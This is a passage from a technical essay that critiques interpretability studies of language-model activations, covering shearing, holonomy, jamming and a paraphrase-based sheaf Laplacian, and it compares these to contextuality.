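where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It is 0 if the two translations agree and 1 if they are exact opposites, while two unrelated rotations give about 0.71. The mean over all links was 0.20. Javidnia proved that high shearing forces the two translations to give different results on the activations in the overlap, as long as those activations vary in every local coordinate. So at least one of the two must be a poor translation, but a good one could still exist.

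*Holonomy* is the net rotation left after going around a closed loop of clusters. Each link contributes a mismatch g = PᵀQ, which is the identity matrix I if P and Q agree. Multiplying the mismatches around a loop gives h, and

D_hol = ‖h − I‖ / √(2k)

To find the loops, Javidnia chose 89 links that connect all 90 clusters without forming a loop, and adjusted the coordinates so that the mismatch on each of them became the identity. Each of the other 84 links then closes one loop, and its remaining mismatch is the holonomy of that loop. The mean holonomy was 0.554 and the maximum was 0.842. The remaining mismatches matched the directly calculated holonomies to about one part in a million, but this agreement confirms an algebraic identity and is not evidence about Llama.

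As a control, he replaced the axes of every cluster with random ones, which raised the mean holonomy to 1.002. A completely random rotation has an expected value of about 1, so the loops in Llama are well short of random. (Javidnia gives 1 as the upper limit of D_hol, but the limit is √2, and the control reached 1.045.)

The result is fairly stable. Mean holonomy stayed between 0.54 and 0.58 with 64, 128 or 256 clusters. It was 0.69 in Qwen 2.5 3B and 0.55 in Gemma 2 2B. In Llama, it ranged from 0.43 at layer 12 to 0.67 at layer 4. When Javidnia kept only the links with the most reliable translations, the mean fell to 0.456, though only 17 loops remained.

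### Jamming

The third obstruction concerns a single cluster. Javidnia trained a separate dictionary for each cluster and defined its *jamming index* as

J = (average number of active atoms) / (effective number of directions that affect predictions)

The first number is the average of (Σ|z_i|)² / Σz_i², where z_i is the strength of atom i. This equals n if n atoms are active at equal strength. The second number is (Σλ_i)² / Σλ_i², where the λ_i are the eigenvalues of G, a matrix built from measurements of how sensitive the model's prediction error is to each atom's strength. A high J means that the cluster has more active atoms than useful directions to keep them apart.

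He also calculated a guaranteed minimum of interference. If n directions of length 1 lie in a space with r dimensions, their overlaps satisfy

Σ (a_i · a_j)² ≥ n²/r − n, summed over all i ≠ j

The three directions at 120 degrees meet this bound exactly. Their six ordered pairs each have a squared overlap of 0.25, for a total of 1.5, which equals 3²/2 − 3. In each cluster, Javidnia looked for a group of atoms in which every pair jointly affects the model's predictions by at least some minimum amount. If the group has more atoms than r, some interference that matters to the predictions is unavoidable.

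He found such a group in 34 or 35 of the 40 clusters he analysed, depending on the random seed, and calls this certified interference. The result partly reflects his choice to give each local dictionary 256 atoms, which usually had to share far fewer effective directions. Atoms can also interfere while each keeps its meaning, as the 120-degree example showed.

The jamming index does not reliably predict how much interference a cluster has. The correlation between the two was 0.63 in Llama, 0.03 in Qwen and −0.08 in Gemma. Within Llama, it varied from 0.81 at layer 8 to 0.07 at layer 24.

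### What the atlas leaves open

Javidnia states several limits. The shearing values depend on the choice of P. All the translations are linear. Holonomy rules out a set of coordinates that would make these particular translations consistent, but it doesn't prove that the underlying space is twisted. He also did not test whether the obstructions affect any practical task.

To check how stable the shearing was, the paper repeatedly resampled the overlap between clusters 3 and 33 and got values between 0.69 and 0.71. But it reports a maximum of 0.374 over all links, and does not explain the difference. Two unrelated rotations would give a value near 0.7.

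Two further problems, which the paper does not discuss, concern the holonomy. The first is that it may be little more than accumulated shearing. If the mismatches on different links are unrelated, a loop of L links has a holonomy of about

D_hol = √(1 − (1 − 2 D_shear²)^L)

With a shearing of 0.20 on every link, this gives 0.53 for four links and 0.58 for five, close to the mean that Javidnia measured. The holonomy may therefore add no information beyond what the separate links provide.

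The second problem is in the definition of g. Q translates u's coordinates into v's, and Pᵀ translates them back, so g is a rotation of u's coordinates. The next mismatch in the loop is a rotation of v's coordinates. Multiplying these two rotations treats the first axis of u as the first axis of v, although Javidnia fitted each cluster's axes separately. Even the sign of each axis is arbitrary, yet flipping a sign can change the result. His proof that holonomy does not depend on the choice of coordinates holds only for matrices that translate one cluster's coordinates into the next cluster's. Multiplying the Q matrices around the loop would meet that condition.

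### A global dictionary with shearing and holonomy

The following calculation, which is also not in Javidnia's paper, suggests that holonomy and shearing would not count against a global dictionary even if they were measured perfectly.

Take activations with only three dimensions and a perfect global dictionary. Its atoms are the perpendicular directions e₁, e₂ and e₃, along with their opposites so that no strength has to be negative. Write x₁, x₂ and x₃ for an activation's coordinates along the three directions. Two clusters keep two local axes each:

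- cluster u has the axes e₁ and e₂
- cluster v has the axes e₁ and cos 60° e₂ + sin 60° e₃.

In the overlap, x₁, x₂ and x₃ each have mean 0 and variance 1. The covariance of x₁ and x₃ is 0.8, because the features they represent often occur together, and x₂ is uncorrelated with both.

The second coordinate in v is 0.5x₂ + 0.866x₃. Cluster u does not record x₃, but x₁ helps to predict it, and the best linear guess is 0.8x₁. The fitted translation is therefore

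T = [[1, 0], [0.693, 0.5]]

The rotation closest to T turns by an angle θ with tan θ = 0.693 / (1 + 0.5), so θ = 24.8°. Comparing the axes directly gives B_vᵀB_u = [[1, 0], [0, 0.5]], whose closest rotation is the identity. The shearing is sin(θ/2) = 0.215, slightly above the mean for Llama.

A third cluster is enough to produce holonomy. Let w have the axes e₁ and cos 30° e₂ + sin 30° e₃, and suppose that x₁ and x₃ are uncorrelated in its overlaps with u and v. The translations to and from w then involve no rotation, so the loop through all three clusters has a net rotation θ of 24.8°. Its D_hol is √2 sin(θ/2), or 0.30.

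Every atom keeps its meaning in this example. The shearing arises because each cluster discards one of the three dimensions, and the holonomy arises because features occur together in only some texts. Both conditions probably hold in Llama, where each cluster keeps 32 of 3,072 dimensions and the texts range from encyclopedia articles to code. Anyone with the complete activation can compare directions in different clusters without a translation.

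Javidnia's study lacks a control for this possibility. His random axes change the local coordinates, but the activations still come from Llama. A researcher could generate synthetic activations from one known dictionary, with features that occur together about as often as in real text, and repeat the analysis. A sparse autoencoder's reconstructions would also work, because they are sums of fixed atoms. If either control gave shearing near 0.20 and holonomy near 0.55, the values for Llama would not be evidence against a global dictionary.

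A layer that needed an atlas of this size could still have a manageable dictionary, because 128 clusters with 256 atoms each make only 32,768 atoms.

### Loops of inputs

Holonomy can also describe a network's response to a gradually changing input. In place of clusters, Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Gauge-Invariant Representation Holonomy*, use a closed path of inputs, such as an image that changes slightly at each of 12 steps until it is back where it started. At each step, they estimate the rotation that best aligns the activations around one point with those around the next. They multiply these rotations into a single matrix H and report

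h = ‖H − I‖ / (2√p)

where p is the number of entries in an activation. h is 0 if no rotation remains after a complete loop, and can be at most 1.

They tested image classifiers, not language models. In a network trained on handwritten digits, h was 6.4 × 10⁻⁷ in the first hidden layer and 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ in the second. In a larger network trained on photographs, h was between 4 × 10⁻⁷ and 6 × 10⁻⁷ in the two layers they measured.

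Values this small could be rounding errors, which are around 10⁻⁷ in ordinary single-precision arithmetic. The published algorithm gives a reason to suspect this, because it uses the same neighbouring activations, with the same centre, for both ends of each step. It therefore aligns a cloud of points with itself, so the best rotation is always the identity. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis use this to prove that h is zero for linear networks, but their argument applies to every other network too.

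Some of their controls suggest the same thing. In one experiment, a path that never left its starting input gave an h of 3.1 × 10⁻⁷, compared with about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ for real loops with a radius of up to 0.02. When they chose the neighbours separately for the two ends of each step, h rose to 0.222, which they regard as an error caused by mismatched neighbours.

Another of their results does not look like rounding error. They moved an image around a small square in two networks, one built to treat shifted images alike and one that does so poorly. The first network gave 8.4 × 10⁻⁷ and the second gave 3.0 × 10⁻⁴. The code may therefore differ from the published algorithm.

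Sevetlidis and Pavlidis also report that h correlates with resistance to adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to fool a classifier. Across four training methods, the correlation was 0.94. But the method with both the highest h and the highest resistance was an outlier whose networks classified only 12% of ordinary images correctly. Across 20 individual networks, the correlation was only 0.22 to 0.28 after adjustment for accuracy on ordinary images.

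### A sheaf built from paraphrases

Paraphrases offer a more direct test of whether a description is stable, because the meaning stays the same while the wording changes. Grant and Wang (2026), in *Gluing Local Contexts into Global Meaning*, use them to build a *cellular sheaf*, the kind of sheaf common in machine learning, with linear maps F that carry vectors from the nodes of a graph to its edges. For an edge e between nodes u and v, the disagreement is

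(δx)_e = F_v x_v − F_u x_u

The *sheaf Laplacian* is the matrix L = δᵀδ. It is useful because xᵀLx is the sum of the squared disagreements over all edges, which is zero exactly when x is a global section.

In Grant and Wang's graph, each node is a sentence and each edge joins two paraphrases, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "Paris is home to the Eiffel Tower". The vector at a node is the sentence's average activation at one layer. The same matrix Pᵀ reduces every activation to 128 coordinates. If Δ_i is the difference between the reduced activations of pair i, Grant and Wang's version of the Laplacian is

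L = (1/N) Σ Δ_i Δ_iᵀ, summed over all N pairs

For a direction w of length 1, wᵀLw is the average squared difference between paraphrases along w. Paraphrases therefore differ least along the eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues and most along those with the largest. Grant and Wang keep 20 of each, and call the first group H⁰ and the second the "H¹ directions".

In sheaf theory, H⁰ is the space of global sections, and H¹ measures the edge data that cannot arise as disagreements between vectors at the nodes. On a triangle, for example, no three numbers a, b and c satisfy b − a = 1, c − b = 1 and a − c = 1, because the left-hand sides add up to 0 and the right-hand sides to 3. In Grant and Wang's basic graph, no two edges share a node, so any difference is possible on each edge. We can give one sentence the vector 0 and choose the other to match. H¹ is therefore zero, as Grant and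 Wang state. They use "H¹ directions" only as a reminder that disagreement is high in those directions. They also prove that L is the covariance of the differences within pairs, so it can be calculated without sheaf theory.

### Stable and unstable directions

Grant and Wang first tested whether the 20 stable directions still contain facts. They took 500 facts with several wordings each, used 70% of them to find the directions and the rest for testing. The task was to match a wording to the right fact among others of the same type, for instance to choose Paris and France over Berlin and Germany. Averaged over eight models, the results were:

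| Representation | Correct matches |
|---|---|
| The 20 most stable directions | 81.6% |
| LEACE, with all but one dimension kept | 64.5% |
| 20 random directions | 51.2% |
| The 20 directions with the most variance overall | 30.5% |

LEACE is an established method for removing a concept from activations. Here it removes the distinction between paraphrases and other pairs, and the stable directions scored 17.1 points higher. But LEACE removes only one direction, and in all eight models it scored the same as the complete activations. The comparison therefore shows that discarding the directions that vary with wording helps to match facts. Methods trained on labels for the facts scored slightly higher than the stable directions, at 83% to 84%.

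Which directions are stable depends on the kind of text, so an auditor could not assume that stable directions found in one kind would work as well in another. When Grant and Wang learned the matrix P from paraphrases of news, questions or deliberately confusing sentences, accuracy on the same facts fell to between 56% and 60%, not far above the accuracy with random directions.

Grant and Wang also tested how much the model uses the directions that vary. They ranked the individual entries of an activation by how much they differ between paraphrases, set the top ones to zero, and measured the change in the model's output. In nine models, the change was 5.6 to 26.5 times larger than for control entries of similar individual variability. Grant and Wang point out that part of this gap reflects the size of the removal, since the control groups had only 13% to 53% of the total variability.

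Removing the 20 H¹ directions from Mistral 7B cut the share of facts it could recall from 46.7% to zero, while removing random directions with matched variance left the share almost unchanged, at 47.0%. So the directions that change with wording carry more than style, and the model needs them to state facts.

By contrast, removing the 20 stable directions typically changed next-word predictions less than removing 20 random ones in eight of the nine models. The stable directions contain enough information to identify a fact, but this experiment provides no evidence that the models rely on that information.

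An earlier version, which Grant and Wang presented at a workshop in 2026, contained only this basic construction and five models. Its ratios for the second test ranged from 3.5, for Mistral 7B, to 26.5. The Mistral ratio used controls matched in total variance. The newer version reports 19.7 for the same model with controls matched entry by entry, so the choice of control matters a great deal. The other four ratios and their confidence intervals are identical in both versions, even though the samples, controls and measures of change are described differently.

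The workshop version also looked for a genuine H¹ by linking sentences with similar activations, which can create cycles. H¹ was nonzero in 8 of 25 settings in GPT-2, but random points gave a nonzero H¹ at comparable rates, so the result is not evidence of structure in the model.

### Cycles through the layers

In the newer version, Grant and Wang create cycles by stacking layers. Two paraphrases at two neighbouring layers form a square, with one edge between the sentences at each layer and one edge from each sentence to itself at the next layer. N pairs of paraphrases and L layers give N(L − 1) independent squares.

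Let y_a and y_b be the reduced activations of the two sentences at the lower layer, y′_a and y′_b those at the upper layer, and R the rotation that best translates lower coordinates into upper ones across all sentences. The edges between sentences have the values y_b − y_a and y′_b − y′_a, and the edges between layers have the translation errors y′_a − Ry_a and y′_b − Ry_b. The *harmonic mass* is the share of the total squared edge values that no assignment of vectors to the nodes can explain. With two layers, random edge values would give an average harmonic mass of 0.25.

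Grant and Wang compared the harmonic mass with how well each model withstands random steering, in which they add a random vector with 30% of the activation's usual length:

| Model | Harmonic mass, two layers | Facts preserved under random steering |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.0001 | 39.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.0001 | 34.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.001 | 36.0% |
| Phi-2 | 0.033 | 27.5% |
| GPT-2 | 0.036 | 9.1% |
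| Llama 2 7B | 0.079 | 4.2% |

The models with a higher harmonic mass tend to lose more facts, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Grant and Wang caution that six models are too few to use the mass as a predictor.

They interpret the mass as a sign that moving to the next layer and switching to a paraphrase do not commute. A short calculation of the sum around one square, which is not in their paper, supports a narrower reading. If we add the edge values in order, and subtract those we cross backwards, everything from the upper layer cancels and the result is

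(y_b − y_a) − R(y_b − y_a)

This is zero whenever R leaves the difference between the paraphrases unchanged. So the sum depends on how the coordinates turn between the two layers, not on the translation's errors.

Suppose there is one coordinate, with the values 1 and 3 for the two sentences. The next layer carries the same information with its axis reversed, so the values become −1 and −3. R is then −1 and both translations are perfect. Yet the sum around the square is 2 + 2 = 4, and the harmonic mass is 0.5, twice the random average. Grant and Wang acknowledge that the mass depends on the coordinates chosen for each layer. If we first translated the lower layer's difference with R, the sum would always be zero.

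They also measured holonomy directly, giving each sentence its own coordinates and following loops through the wordings of a fact or through several facts of the same type. In four models, the average size of ‖H − I‖ was between 2.5 and 3.1, compared with about 4 for random rotations. Shuffling the wordings among facts of the same type gave values between 2.4 and 2.8, which were not significantly different from the unshuffled values in any model. The values also fell as they used more tokens per sentence, so some of the apparent holonomy was sampling noise. On synthetic data with no true holonomy, their method gave almost exactly zero. Javidnia reports no comparable test, though a test on synthetic data from a realistic dictionary would be harder to pass than these two checks.

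### Comparison with contextuality

Contextuality in the strict sense is a property of probability tables. The measurements in these papers have other inputs:

| | Local data | Do the data agree on overlaps? | What is missing or present globally? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specker's triangle | a probability table for each pair of questions | yes | no joint distribution exists |
| Javidnia's shearing and holonomy | 32 coordinates for each cluster | only approximately, after translation | the complete activation exists |
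| Paraphrase disagreement | an activation for each sentence | only along the stable directions | disagreement already rules out a global section |
| Harmonic mass | differences between sentences and between layers | depends on the coordinates | the recorded activations exist at every node |

In the second row, each activation has coordinates in all 128 clusters at once, so the local data do not conflict with a global object. The third row resembles signalling, since the local data differ before they are combined. All of these studies start from activations that a researcher can record together, so the activations' values have a joint distribution. No amount of shearing, holonomy or harmonic mass could therefore show contextuality.

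By Vorob'ev's theorem, contextuality requires contexts that overlap in a cycle, and holonomy also requires a loop, by definition. But contextuality is a property of probability tables, which have no coordinate systems to rotate, and holonomy compares coordinate systems without using the probability of any outcome. None of these papers provides the theorem needed to translate one into the other.

A holonomy of zero would not establish a global dictionary either. In the earlier example of sports and court reports, x₁ means "injury" in one kind of report and "appeal" in the other. If a researcher put the two kinds in separate clusters, x₁ would be the main axis of both, and the natural translation between them would leave it unchanged. Shearing and holonomy would both be zero, even though x₁ means something different in each cluster.
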